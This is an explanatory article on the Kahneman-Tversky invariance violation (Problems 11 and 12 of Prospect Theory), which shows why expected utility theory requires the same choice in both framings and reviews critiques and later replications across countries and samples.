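# The Kahneman-Tversky invariance violation: opposite choices between the same prospects described as gains and as losses

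## The two choice problems and the theory they test

When people choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble, most take the sure amount if the outcomes are presented as gains, and most gamble if they are presented as losses, even when both versions leave them with the same sums at the same odds. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported this invariance violation in *Prospect Theory* (1979), using a pair of short questionnaire items. It counts against expected utility theory, which economists had long used both as a standard of rational choice and as a description of what people do.

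The two choices are Problems 11 and 12 of the paper, and a different group of about seventy people answered each. Problem 11 begins, "In addition to whatever you own, you have been given 1,000." The respondent then chooses between an even chance of winning 1,000 more (option A) and a sure gain of 500 (option B). In Problem 12 the bonus is 2,000, and the respondent chooses between an even chance of losing 1,000 (option C) and a sure loss of 500 (option D). The amounts are in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 a month. Respondents imagined the situation and indicated what they would do, and no money changed hands.

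| | Bonus | Gamble | Sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 11 | 1,000 | A: even chance of winning 1,000 or nothing (16%) | B: win 500 (84%) |
| Problem 12 | 2,000 | C: even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing (69%) | D: lose 500 (31%) |

In the first problem, 84 percent chose the sure option, B, but in the second only 31 percent chose the sure option, D. This is odd because B and D both leave a person 1,500 richer, while A and C both give an even chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 richer.

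Either majority alone would be unsurprising, because expected utility theory allows a cautious person to take the safe 1,500 and a bolder one to gamble on getting 2,000. The switch between the groups needs explaining, and stating exactly what it contradicts requires some terms from decision theory.

### Prospects and expected utility

Each of the four options is a prospect, an option that yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky write a prospect as $(x_1, p_1; \ldots; x_n, p_n)$, where the person gets outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$ and the probabilities add up to 1. They leave out outcomes of zero, so option A is (1,000, .50). A sure amount is a prospect with a single outcome, so option B is (500).

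People do not seem to choose between prospects by expected value, which is the sum of each possible amount multiplied by its probability. In an example from *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984), a large majority prefers 800 dollars for sure to an 85 percent chance of 1,000 dollars, although the gamble has an expected value of 850 dollars. Daniel Bernoulli suggested in 1738 that people are cautious in this way because they average how much the money is worth to them, and an extra 100 dollars is worth less to someone who has 1,100 dollars than to someone who has 100. This subjective worth is now called utility. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, and the theory holds that people choose the prospect with the highest expected utility.

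Suppose, for illustration, that a person has no other money and that the utility of a sum to them is its square root. They can choose either a gamble with an even chance of 10,000 or nothing, or 4,000 for sure. The utility of 10,000 is 100 and the utility of nothing is 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 50. The sure 4,000 has a utility of about 63. The person therefore takes the 4,000, although the gamble has an expected value of 5,000, and would accept any sure sum above 2,500 instead of the gamble.

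The square root does this because its curve is concave, meaning it keeps rising but gets flatter as the sums grow. A step down from any middle amount therefore loses more utility than an equal step up gains, so an even gamble between the two has lower expected utility than staying in the middle. Risk aversion is the preference for a sure amount over any risky prospect with the same expected value, and within expected utility theory it is equivalent to having a concave utility curve. Someone whose curve gets steeper instead would be risk seeking and would take the gamble, but both kinds of people maximize expected utility.

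Problems 11 and 12 test these attitudes cleanly because the gamble and the sure option in each problem have the same expected value, a gain of 500 in Problem 11 and a loss of 500 in Problem 12. Most respondents made the risk-averse choice in Problem 11 and the risk-seeking choice in Problem 12.

### Utility of what?

The person in the square-root example had no other money, so the prize was the same as their total wealth after winning it. For someone who already owns a house and some savings, utility could depend on the prize alone or on everything they would own after winning it. Most applications of the theory assign utility to final states. A final state is everything a person owns after the choice and the chance event, including any bonus.

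Kahneman and Tversky spell this out as one of three tenets on which, they argue, the application of expected utility theory rests:

1. **Expectation.** The utility of a prospect is its expected utility: $U(x_1, p_1; \ldots; x_n, p_n) = p_1u(x_1) + \ldots + p_nu(x_n)$.
2. **Asset integration.** A person who owns $w$ finds a prospect acceptable if and only if $U(w + x_1, p_1; \ldots; w + x_n, p_n) > u(w)$. In words, people add the outcomes to what they already own and value the total.
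3. **Risk aversion.** The utility function $u$ is concave.

The first is the core of the theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it in the 1940s from a handful of axioms about preference, one of which is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Most economic applications add the third, but the theory does not require it, as the risk-seeking person above shows.

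The second tenet matters most for the two problems. It requires theorists to describe even a small bet in terms of the bettor's total wealth. In an example Kahneman and Tversky use in their 1984 article, a 20-dollar bet on a coin toss becomes a choice between current wealth $W$ and an even chance of $W + 20$ or $W - 20$. They call this representation psychologically unrealistic, since people ordinarily think of such a bet as winning or losing 20 dollars. It was still customary in decision analysis, and business students were taught it as standard advice.

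The expectation formula can also be used without asset integration. The economist Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 that utility attaches to gains and losses instead of final positions, but he kept the formula. That is why Kahneman and Tversky criticize utility theory "as it is commonly interpreted and applied". Under the first two tenets, anyone who takes B should also take D, and anyone who takes A should also take C, whatever their taste for risk. If the third tenet also holds, they must choose the sure option both times.

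### Invariance

All three tenets depend on invariance, the requirement that equivalent descriptions of a choice problem lead to the same preference, though it is seldom stated separately. Kahneman and Tversky's 1984 article gives a practical test: if people would recognize two versions as equivalent when shown both together, they should make the same choice when shown either one alone.

In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1981) called the same idea extensionality, a term from logic. It means that a person's choice depends on the set of available options, not on how that set is described. Arrow thought this element of rationality "so elementary that we hardly notice it", and illustrated it with a shopper whose income doubles on the same day as every price. The numbers change, but the shopper can afford exactly the same baskets of goods as before,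 so economists confidently infer that the shopper will buy the same basket.

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman also observed that theorists assume invariance tacitly in how they characterize options, rather than stating it as a testable axiom. A decision model usually treats a prospect as a random variable, which amounts to a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The list omits the wording of the original question. Two descriptions with the same list are therefore the same object in the model, so the model cannot represent a preference for one over the other.

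Invariance is harder to apply to Problems 11 and 12. "Ninety of a hundred patients survive" and "ten of a hundred patients die" plainly state the same fact. The two money problems are less clearly equivalent, because the bonus is 1,000 in one and 2,000 in the other. They describe the same problem only under asset integration, where the bonus is added into the total along with the prize or the loss. Similarly, doubling both prices and income makes no difference to Arrow's shopper if the shopper cares only about goods. A larger bonus followed by a loss makes no difference if the respondent cares only about final states. The charge that people violate invariance here therefore depends on a view about what they ought to care about.

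### How the finding got its names

The pair of problems has gone by several names, and each carries a slightly different idea of what is going on. In a draft from April 1977, Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Prospect Theory*, called it the reference effect. People take the status quo as a reference point, the level from which they count outcomes as gains or losses, and two problems with identical final states but different reference points can then draw different answers. (The draft numbers the problems I and II and swaps the letters of the gambles and the sure options. Its name for the second tenet is "Asset Position".)

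By 1979 the same two problems appeared under a different heading, the isolation effect, which is the tendency to ignore what the options have in common and compare only their differences. Within each problem, the bonus is common to both options, so respondents ignore it and choose between gains in one problem and between losses in the other. The other example under that heading is a two-stage game in which people disregard the first stage, which their choice cannot affect.

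Two years later, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) introduced the vocabulary of framing that is still used. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* defined a "decision frame" as a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice. A framing effect is a change in preference caused only by a change in description. The article's first example was a public-health problem about saving or losing lives, but by 1986 Tversky and Kahneman had also classed the bonus problems, now in dollars and with smaller sums, as framing problems.

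The terms "Kahneman-Tversky paradox" and "invariance violation" come from *Mathematical Structure of Quantum Decision Theory* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2008), which models choice with mathematics from the quantum theory of measurement. Two later works in the same line of research, *Quantum decision making by social agents* (2012) and *Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023), include "Kahneman-Tversky paradox" in their lists of known paradoxes. Both list "isolation effects" separately, although the two choice problems first appeared in print under that heading.

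More confusingly, Yukalov and Sornette use "invariance" in a sense of their own. They mean that all four prospects have the same expected utility, so that swapping one for another leaves the number unchanged. To get this they assume that the middle sum has exactly the average utility of the other two. For Problems 11 and 12, leaving earlier wealth aside, the assumption reads

$$u(1{,}500) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,u(1{,}000) + u(2{,}000)\,].$$

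A person whose preferences fit this equation is indifferent between the gamble and the sure option, so a clear majority in either problem alone looks like a departure from the theory.

The assumption is stronger than the finding needs, and it conflicts with the third tenet, since a concave curve always gives the middle sum more utility than the average of the utilities of the two outer sums. (With the square root from earlier, the sure 1,500 comes out at 38.7 and the gamble at 38.2.) Under the theory, a risk-averse person should choose B, so the 84 percent who did are not an anomaly. Kahneman and Tversky rely on a weaker premise that is harder to reject, which is that in final states A is the same prospect as C, and B the same as D. Expected utility theory can accommodate a majority for B and D, or one for A and C, but not the majorities they observed for B in the first problem and C in the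 second.

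## Why expected utility theory requires the same choice in both problems

Let $w$ be the respondent's initial wealth. In Problem 11, the bonus raises it to $w + 1{,}000$. Option A then adds either 1,000 or nothing at equal odds, so the respondent ends up with $w + 2{,}000$ or $w + 1{,}000$, while option B adds 500, which leaves $w + 1{,}500$ for certain. In Problem 12, the bonus raises wealth to $w + 2{,}000$. Option C takes away either 1,000 or nothing at equal odds, which leaves $w + 1{,}000$ or $w + 2{,}000$, as in option A. Option D takes away 500, which leaves $w + 1{,}500$, as in option B. Kahneman and Tversky made the second problem from the first by adding 1,000 to the bonus and subtracting 1,000 from every outcome, so final wealth is the same in both.

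The expectation formula therefore gives

$$U(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}u(w + 1{,}000) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(w + 2{,}000) = U(C),$$

$$U(B) = u(w + 1{,}500) = U(D).$$

Someone who strictly prefers B to A has $U(B) > U(A)$. If they also strictly prefer C to D, then $U(C) > U(D)$, which is the same as $U(A) > U(B)$. These inequalities contradict each other, whatever the shape of the person's utility curve and however much they owned beforehand.

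Kahneman and Tversky also illustrate the point with a choice between owning $100,000 in total and an even chance of owning $95,000 or $105,000. Someone who has $95,000 will think of this as a choice between gains, and someone who has $105,000 will think of it as a choice between losses. Under expected utility theory the starting point is irrelevant, because a total of $100,000 has the same utility whether the person started with less or more.

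The algebra applies to one person, but the 1979 answers came from two separate groups. Suppose the groups differed only by chance. Under expected utility theory, each person with a strict preference must take the sure option in both problems or in neither, whatever their wealth or taste for risk. The share taking it should then be about the same in each group, but it was 84 percent in Problem 11 and 31 percent in Problem 12. With about seventy people per group, that gap is more than six times its standard error. If the observed shares held for the whole population, at least 53 percent of people (84 plus 69, minus 100) would choose B in Problem 11 and C in Problem 12.

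### When all four prospects tie

So far there are two expected utilities, one for the gamble and one for the sure sum. Yukalov and Sornette's "invariance" also requires these two to be equal, and whether they are depends on the utility curve. The table shows both expected utilities under three curves for a person with no other money.

| Utility of a total $x$ | Gamble (A and C) | Sure sum (B and D) | Choice in both problems |
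|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1,500 | 1,500 | either |
| $\ln x$ | 7.254 | 7.313 | sure sum |
| $x^2$ | 2,500,000 | 2,250,000 | gamble |

Of the curves shown, only the linear one in the first row produces a four-way tie. Other curves could too if they met Yukalov and Sornette's midpoint condition, which puts the utility of 1,500 halfway between those of 1,000 and 2,000. A person with logarithmic utility prefers the sure sum in both problems, and a person with squared utility prefers the gamble in both. Each of these people is consistent, and none of them strictly prefers the majority answer in both problems.

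The logarithmic figures look nearly equal, but the difference between them means little until it is converted into money. For this person the gamble is worth the same as a sure total of about 1,414, so they would give up as much as 86 of the 1,500 to avoid it. If the same person had savings of 10,000, the most they would give up drops to about 11, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range, and 1,000 is a short range for someone with 10,000. Prior wealth therefore greatly affects how much the person loses by choosing wrongly, but not whether the two choices should agree.

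Linear utility also makes invariance easy to satisfy. Adding the same sum to every outcome raises the expected value of both options equally, so a person who ranks prospects by expected money can ignore the bonus and still rank them correctly. Tversky and Kahneman name ranking by expected money as one of two ways people could satisfy invariance. The other is to convert every problem to a standard form before evaluating it, such as a list of final sums with their probabilities. The derivation above starts with this conversion, and with most curved utility functions a person has to do it to be sure of ranking the options correctly.

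### Equal probability and equal utility

Yukalov and Sornette set the problem up with three sums of money, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, in rising order. For each prospect they list the probabilities of receiving the three sums:

- for the two gambles, A and C: 0.5, 0, 0.5
- for the two sure options, B and D: 0, 1, 0

They add the midpoint condition, which makes all four expected utilities equal. They then write the majority choices as the inequalities $U(A) < U(B)$ and $U(C) > U(D)$, which contradict that equality.

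The midpoint condition is unnecessary here. Since A and C have the same list of probabilities, as do B and D, the two inequalities conflict whatever the utility of the middle sum.

The midpoint condition affects what it means to swap one prospect for another. Yukalov and Sornette describe expected utility as invariant under "permutations or replacements" among the four. Suppose someone meets the condition, has no other money, and prefers B to a sure total of 1,400. If we replace B with A, they will still prefer it to the 1,400, because its expected utility is the same. But the swap changes their final sum, which is always 1,500 under B and never 1,500 under A. Replacing A with C changes neither the final sums nor the odds. Invariance in Tversky and Kahneman's sense covers only swaps like A for C, so a cautious person can refuse to trade B for A and still be consistent.

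When Yukalov and Sornette come to explain the paradox with their own theory, they state the equality differently:

$$\sum_j p(A_n X_j) = \text{const} \qquad (n = 1, 2, 3, 4).$$

Here $A_n$ means choosing the $n$th prospect, $X_j$ means receiving the $j$th sum, and $p(A_n X_j)$ is the joint probability of the two. They write that this condition makes the expected utilities invariant, but as it stands that doesn't follow. In the ordinary way of writing prospects, the probabilities of a prospect's outcomes always add up to 1, so the condition would be true of any four prospects if it referred to these probabilities. Yet anyone who likes money gives a sure 1,000 and a sure 2,000 different utilities, even though both have a total probability of 1.

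The joint probabilities in the paper add up to 1 across all the prospects together, unlike ordinary joint probabilities, so with four prospects the condition assigns a quarter to each. This makes the condition a substantive claim, roughly that a person has no more reason to choose one prospect than another. But Yukalov and Sornette construct each joint probability from a conditional probability and a weight attached to the sum of money, and the utility function appears in neither. Deriving equal expected utilities from equal joint probabilities therefore requires a further rule connecting the probability of a choice with the utility of what is chosen.

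Their later work has such a rule. Yukalov and Sornette (2018), in *Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory*, give each prospect a "utility factor", the share of people who would choose it on rational grounds alone. The factors of the prospects on offer add up to 1, and a prospect's factor may not fall when its expected utility rises. This requirement still allows two prospects with unequal expected utilities to have equal factors. Yukalov (2022), in *Quantification of emotions in decision making*, rules that out with a simpler definition. When expected utilities are positive, each prospect's factor is its expected utility divided by the sum of the expected utilities of all the prospects.

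With linear utility, a sure 1,000 now gets a share of one third and a sure 2,000 gets two thirds, even though the probabilities within each prospect add up to 1. Each of the four prospects in Problems 11 and 12, counted as final totals, gets 1,500 out of 6,000, or a quarter. So equal shares do imply equal expected utilities under this definition, but the equality still comes from the midpoint condition, which the shares only restate.

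### Could people be breaking ties?

A person can give both majority answers without violating expected utility theory only if they are indifferent between the gamble and the sure sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) sets out the usual link between preference and choice, which is that a person may choose any option unless they strictly prefer another. An indifferent person could therefore take the sure sum when the question mentions gains and the gamble when it mentions losses.

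A choice shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as the rejected one. Choosing B shows that $U(B) \geq U(A)$. Choosing C shows that $U(C) \geq U(D)$, or equivalently $U(A) \geq U(B)$. The two choices are compatible only if $U(A) = U(B)$, which is the midpoint condition and gives all four prospects equal utility. Yukalov and Sornette assume this condition in order to state the paradox, but an expected utility maximizer could have made these choices only if it holds, so assuming it weakens the case against the theory.

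Later papers in the same line of research treat Kahneman and Tversky's choices as ties. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares them to the problem of Buridan's donkey, which has no reason to choose either of two equally good heaps of hay. The paper adopts linear utility for simplicity and examines 18 choices between prospects of equal or nearly equal utility. Yukalov concludes that standard utility theory is "not applicable" to such cases and adds an attraction factor, a term for how appealing or repellent a prospect feels. But if the theory does not apply to these choices, they cannot contradict it. Showing a contradiction requires showing that people's preferences were strict.

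A small change to the amounts, a sweetener, would show this. Reduce the sure gain in Problem 11 from 500 to 490 and leave Problem 12 alone. A person who was indifferent before now has a reason to gamble in Problem 11, since the sure option has become worse and the gamble has not. Suppose they take the 490 anyway, and still gamble in Problem 12. Then

$$u(w + 1{,}490) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}u(w + 1{,}000) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(w + 2{,}000) \;\geq\; u(w + 1{,}500),$$

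which is impossible for anyone who prefers more money to less. Tie-breaking can't account for it, because there is no longer a tie that would permit both choices.

Logically, a cut of any size is enough, but in practice a larger one is better because it also addresses people who are nearly indifferent. The person with logarithmic utility and savings of 10,000 valued the sure option at only about 11 more than the gamble, and a slight effect of the wording might outweigh that difference. Such a reversal would violate the theory but should hardly worry an economist. A reversal that persisted after a cut of 100 would be much harder to dismiss.

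There is good reason to think that most people in Problem 11 strictly preferred the sure 500 to the gamble and would have chosen the sure gain even if it had been somewhat smaller. Kahneman and Tversky report that most people value an even chance of 1,000 at between 300 and 400 for sure, over a wide range of wealth. If people add the bonus to their wealth, as asset integration requires, it moves them only a little way along that range. Most of them should still take a sure gain of 400 over the gamble, so they must strictly prefer 500. Strict preference in one problem is enough for the derivation, because if $U(B) > U(A)$, even a reluctant choice of C over D contradicts the theory.

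Other choices support this less directly. In Kahneman and Tversky's Problem 3, 80 percent of respondents took a sure 3,000 over an 80 percent chance of 4,000, giving up 200 in expected value. When the same amounts were losses, 92 percent took the gamble, also giving up 200 in expected value. Tversky and Kahneman found that 84 percent would take a sure $240 over a one-in-four chance of $1,000, which is worth $250 on average. Someone with linear utility would have chosen the other option in all three cases, so this simplest explanation of a tie does not describe most respondents. These problems don't test invariance, because no bonus made the final states match and a suitably curved utility function could explain any one of the choices.

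Randomness alone does not explain the opposite choices either. If people sometimes waver, but the chance of choosing an option depends only on the expected utilities of the two options, that chance is the same in both problems. Yukalov's formula has this form before he adds attraction. For logarithmic utility with no other wealth, it gives the sure sum a share of 50.2 percent in both Problem 11 and Problem 12. Another formula of this form might give 84 percent or 31 percent in both problems, but not 84 percent in one and 31 percent in the other. The shares can differ only if the description of the problem also affects the chance of choosing each option.

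### Why the independence axiom is not at fault

Most of the well-known evidence against expected utility theory concerns its independence axiom, but the evidence from Problems 11 and 12 does not. Under this axiom, a person who prefers one prospect to another should keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportions.

Compare the paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, a survey of rivals to the standard theory, presents it as two choices:

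| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for sure | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the safer option in Choice 1 and the riskier one in Choice 2. Under expected utility theory, these can't both be strict preferences, because the choices differ only in an 89 percent chance that both options share, which yields $1 million in Choice 1 and nothing in Choice 2. But the table contains four different distributions of money, so a theorist can give up independence, keep the idea that each distribution has a value, and look for a rule that ranks the four as people do. Starmer calls such theories "conventional", and by 2000 there were many of them.

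Problems 11 and 12 contain only two distributions of final wealth. Let $V$ be any rule that gives each distribution a value. Then $V(A) = V(C)$ and $V(B) = V(D)$ because the distributions in each pair are the same, which leads to the same contradiction as before. The expectation formula is one such rule, and the proof does not depend on any property specific to it.

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin first proposed in a version of 1982, is one of the best-known alternatives. A person using it starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds the improvement offered by each better one, multiplied by a transformed probability of doing at least that well. For the gamble in both problems this gives

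$$V = u(w + 1{,}000) + g(\tfrac{1}{2})\,[\,u(w + 2{,}000) - u(w + 1{,}000)\,],$$

where $g$ is the function that transforms probabilities. Take linear utility and no other wealth. If $g(\tfrac{1}{2})$ is 0.4, the gamble has a value of 1,400 and the person takes the sure 1,500 in both problems. If it is 0.6, the gamble has a value of 1,600 and the person gambles in both. The theory can explain Allais's pattern with a suitable $g$, but no $g$ will split B from D.

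Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed in the 1980s, does not require preferences to be transitive, but it still requires the same choice in both problems if outcomes are measured in final wealth. In this theory, people compare what they get with what the other option would have given them in the same circumstances, and their preferences can run in a circle. Both problems compare a final wealth of 1,500 with 2,000 if the coin lands one way and with 1,000 if it lands the other, so the possible regrets are the same.

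All these theories assume invariance. Starmer, who calls it description invariance, cites its breakdown as a sign that the failures of expected utility theory may "run deeper than violations of independence". The reference entry *Non-expected Utility Theory* lists effects of the reference point separately from violations of the independence axiom. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman cited a dozen works that gave up independence (which they call cancellation) but kept invariance. They objected that the theory cannot be rescued by weakening invariance in the same way to fit the data.

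A person can also follow the expectation formula and still reverse their choice. Suppose a person ignores the bonus, assigns each gain the square root of its size, and assigns each loss minus the square root of its size. Option B then scores 22.4 and option A 15.8, so the person takes the sure gain. Option C scores −15.8 and option D −22.4, so the person gambles on the loss. This person obeys the expectation formula and the independence axiom over gains and losses, but has abandoned asset integration.

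## How well the reversal holds up in experiments

In the 1979 study, 70 people answered Problem 11 and 68 others answered Problem 12. The respondents were students and university faculty, who filled in anonymous booklets of at most a dozen problems. Kahneman and Tversky told them that there was no correct answer and that the aim was to find out how people choose. The order of the problems varied between booklets. Each problem also came in two versions with the options on opposite sides, so a habit of ticking the left-hand option could not have produced the majorities. Groups in Stockholm and Michigan also answered some of the problems, with much the same results.

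The hypothetical sums were large. The sure gain of 500 was a sixth of a typical family's monthly income, and the bonus in Problem 12 was two thirds of that income.

### What two separate groups can show

Nobody in the 1979 study answered both problems, so it contains no example of one person reversing a preference. If the shares choosing each option held for the whole population, between 53 and 69 percent of people would reverse. The upper limit is 69 percent because everyone who reverses in this direction chooses C, and 69 percent chose C.

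With groups this small, the minimum of 53 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points. The true minimum could therefore be around 40 percent, which is still a large share of the population but not a majority.

The minimum share of people who reversed their choices also falls quickly as the majorities shrink. *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory* (Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin, 2019) gives an example in which 60 percent choose one option in the first problem and 60 percent choose the opposite option in the second. The majorities conflict, as they did in 1979, yet 80 percent of people may have answered both problems consistently. To find out how many people reverse, researchers have to give both problems to the same people, and two large replications did this.

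### A replication in 19 countries

Ruggeri and colleagues ran the larger replication, reported in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020). In the summer of 2019, they gave 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. Everyone answered all 17 online, in random order.

The money was again hypothetical, but the researchers scaled the amounts to local incomes. They put the typical American household income at about 6,000 dollars a month, twice the Israeli figure of 3,000 pounds, so they doubled the amounts for Americans. The American version of Problem 11 had a bonus of 2,000 dollars and a sure gain of 1,000. The researchers kept the original numbers in Austria, Belgium, Germany and Ireland.

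The wording also changed slightly. In the original, the bonus came on top of whatever the respondent owned. The new version began, "Imagine we gave you 1,000 right now to play a game." This ties the bonus more closely to the choice, so people should be a little more likely to add it to the outcomes of each option.

Across all countries together, a majority still took the sure gain in Problem 11 and a majority still gambled in Problem 12, and either majority is very unlikely to be due to chance. In every one of the 19 countries, the share who gambled was also significantly higher when the problem mentioned losses. The few 1979 comparisons that failed in any country all tested the reflection effect, the reversal of a preference when gains become losses of the same size. Unlike Problems 11 and 12, those comparisons include no bonus to make the final sums equal. The reversal between Problems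 11 and 12, which conflicts most directly with expected utility theory, therefore replicated more reliably than some results that conflict with it less.

When Ruggeri and colleagues examined each problem in each country separately, 77 percent of the effects were smaller than in the original 1979 study. One possible reason is that people have since heard about this research. A third of the participants knew of loss aversion, the idea that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, and many others guessed that it was true. Those who guessed correctly were slightly less likely to reverse in Problems 11 and 12 (their odds were about 18 percent lower), but the effect was barely significant. The researchers conclude that awareness cannot fully explain the weaker effects. They add that the original study may have overestimated some effects because its groups were small.

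The same people answered both problems, so they could have noticed the conflict. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to correct such inconsistencies once they became aware of them. But the two problems appeared in random positions among 15 others, so probably few participants connected them.

### A sample that mostly took the sure option

Millroth and colleagues got a different result from United States residents recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. In their study, 346 people answered all 16 problems and another 1,287 answered one problem each. Nobody in the second group answered Problem 12 because its survey link failed, so that group could not provide a comparison like the one in 1979 between people who had seen only Problem 11 and people who had seen only Problem 12.

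The table gives the share of participants who chose the gamble. The last two rows come from a follow-up with about 200 new participants. In the main study the sure option had always come second, so the researchers wanted to check that people weren't simply choosing whatever was on the right.

| Respondents | Gambled in Problem 11 | Gambled in Problem 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, separate groups of 70 and 68 | 16% | 69% |
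| Millroth and colleagues, 346 people who answered both | 20% | 34% |
| Millroth and colleagues, 85 people who saw only Problem 11 | 40% | no answers |
| Follow-up, gamble listed first | 20% | 30% |
| Follow-up, sure option listed first | 24% | 33% |

In all three samples that answered both problems, more people gambled in Problem 12 than in Problem 11, but about two thirds still accepted the sure loss. The position of the options made little difference.

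The 40 percent in the third row is harder to interpret. People who saw Problem 11 on its own gambled twice as often as people who saw it among the other problems, and slightly more often than the 346 did in Problem 12. Without answers from people who saw only Problem 12, we can't tell whether the shift would also appear between separate groups. In their main analysis, the researchers pooled their first two samples and found the answers about 4.5 times as likely if the true shares differed between the problems as if they were the same, which is only moderate evidence of a difference. The 346 people who answered both problems provide clearer evidence.

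Of these 346 people, 25 percent showed the 1979 pattern of taking the sure gain and then gambling on the loss. Combined with the shares in the table, this implies that about 12 percent did the opposite, 8 percent gambled both times, and 55 percent took the sure option both times. Nearly two thirds therefore chose consistently.

Some of the reversals are probably careless answers. A person who would normally take the sure option both times can slip in either problem, so carelessness should produce reversals in both directions. If it accounts for the 12 percent who reversed in the direction opposite to the prediction, it may account for about as many of the 25 percent who reversed as predicted. That would leave roughly one person in eight whose choice changed because of the description, far below the minimum of one in two that the 1979 shares imply.

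The 1979 pattern was no more common in the other two comparisons that prospect theory explains by how people value gains and losses. Across all three, an average of 23 percent of people showed it. Nobody showed all nine effects the researchers tested, and more than half showed three or fewer.

Millroth and colleagues, who had trouble reproducing the effect with this pair of problems, write that several earlier studies failed to find it. They cite a 1999 article by Romanus and Gärling on how prior outcomes influence risky decisions.

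### A shift in shares and a reversal of majorities

The two replications appear to contradict each other partly because the researchers used different criteria. Ruggeri and colleagues counted a comparison as replicated if the shares differed significantly in the same direction as in 1979. Millroth and colleagues looked for opposite majorities. The results from Millroth and colleagues' 346 participants meet the first criterion for Problems 11 and 12, since the share who gambled rose from 20 to 34 percent. They fail the second because 34 percent is not a majority.

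The first criterion is the relevant one for testing expected utility theory. Because the theory requires equal shares, a rise from 20 to 34 percent contradicts it just as a rise from 40 to 54 percent would. The second rise crosses the halfway mark only because the gamble was already more popular. Millroth and colleagues note that changing the amounts to make the gamble more attractive might restore the opposite majorities. They also warn against being too easily satisfied with a shift, because in a large enough sample some people will show almost any pattern a theorist might predict.

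The size of the shift still matters for judging how common the reversal is. In 1979, the odds of gambling were about twelve times as high in Problem 12 as in Problem 11, but among the 346 Americans they were twice as high.

Some disagreement remains whichever criterion is used. In the pooled data from 19 countries, the majority choices in the two problems were opposite, while in the American sample a clear majority took the sure option in both. Ruggeri and colleagues describe the discrepancies between the studies as "mostly illusory" and identify three problems on which the results differ. They don't include Problem 12, although the two samples had opposite majorities on it.

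### Does skill with numbers explain the difference?

Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that their participants, two thirds of whom had been to university, may have been better with numbers than those of Millroth and colleagues. Millroth and colleagues sought people with a wide range of numeracy, the ability to understand and reason with numbers, and measured it with a four-question test. Nearly three quarters of their participants answered at most one question correctly. Millroth and colleagues point out that the studies that most consistently reproduced the 1979 results used university participants, who are likely to score well.

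One might expect people who are good with numbers to be more consistent, but in this study they showed more of the 1979 effects. The increase was confined to effects that prospect theory attributes to the way people treat probabilities, such as the certainty effect. For Problems 11 and 12 there was no clear trend:

| Correct answers on the numeracy test | People | Showed the 1979 reversal |
|---|---|---|
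| 0 | 130 | 22% |
| 1 | 99 | 35% |
| 2 | 75 | 16% |
| 3 | 34 | 32% |
| 4 | 8 | 0% |

No numeracy group had a majority that gambled in Problem 12. Numeracy is therefore a poor explanation for the different results on this pair, even if it helps explain those on the certainty problems. But only eight people answered every numeracy question correctly, so the evidence on highly numerate people is limited. A group of them might still behave more like the students and faculty of 1979.

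Payment is not an obvious explanation either. About a quarter of the participants in the 19-country study were also paid recruits from an online platform. On a few other problems, most of them chose differently from the 1979 majority, but Ruggeri and colleagues report no such difference on the bonus problems. It remains unclear why the American sample was so reluctant to gamble on losses.

Millroth and colleagues suggest that the less numerate people may have found the calculations difficult and fallen back on the simple rule of avoiding the option with the worst possible outcome. This rule selects the sure option in both problems. In Problem 11 the gamble could leave them with no gain, while the sure option guaranteed 500. In Problem 12 the gamble could cost them 1,000, while the sure option cost only 500.

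Someone who always chooses the option with the better minimum satisfies invariance without considering the bonus, because adding 1,000 to every outcome, or subtracting it, doesn't change which option that is. The 55 percent who took the sure option twice behaved as expected utility theory says a cautious person should, but they may not have added the bonus to their wealth. Consistent choices in these two problems are therefore only weak evidence for asset integration, although a systematic shift between the problems is strong evidence against it.

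### When people can see the final sums

Kalinowski (2020), in *From Expected Utility Theory to Prospect Theory*, stated the options as final wealth, so participants did not have to add gains or losses to their starting amount. He adapted an example from one of Kahneman's books and gave it to 90 doctoral students at a Polish university of economics. The students first imagined that they had 1 million and chose between ending up with 2 million for sure and an even chance of ending up with 1 million or 4 million. They then imagined that they had 4 million and faced the same two options. The sure 2 million is a gain for someone with 1 million and a heavy loss for someone with 4 million.

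The starting point made almost no difference, with 63 percent of the students gambling in the first case and 62 percent in the second. Invariance held here, since the final sums were the same in both cases and so was the majority's choice.

The experiment differs from Problems 11 and 12 in three ways that could each have encouraged consistency. The students saw both choices on one page and could compare them. The options were stated as final sums, so a student who ignored the starting wealth would give the same answer twice, whereas a respondent who ignores the bonus in the original problems gives different answers. The gamble also had a higher expected value, 2.5 million against 2 million, which gave students a reason to choose it in both cases.

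It is also difficult to use the result to choose between theories. Kalinowski calculated that cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 revision of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, favours the gamble in both cases too with its standard settings, so consistent gambling does not count against it. He does not treat the result as evidence against reference points, and concludes that researchers need to pay more attention to how they formulate the problems.

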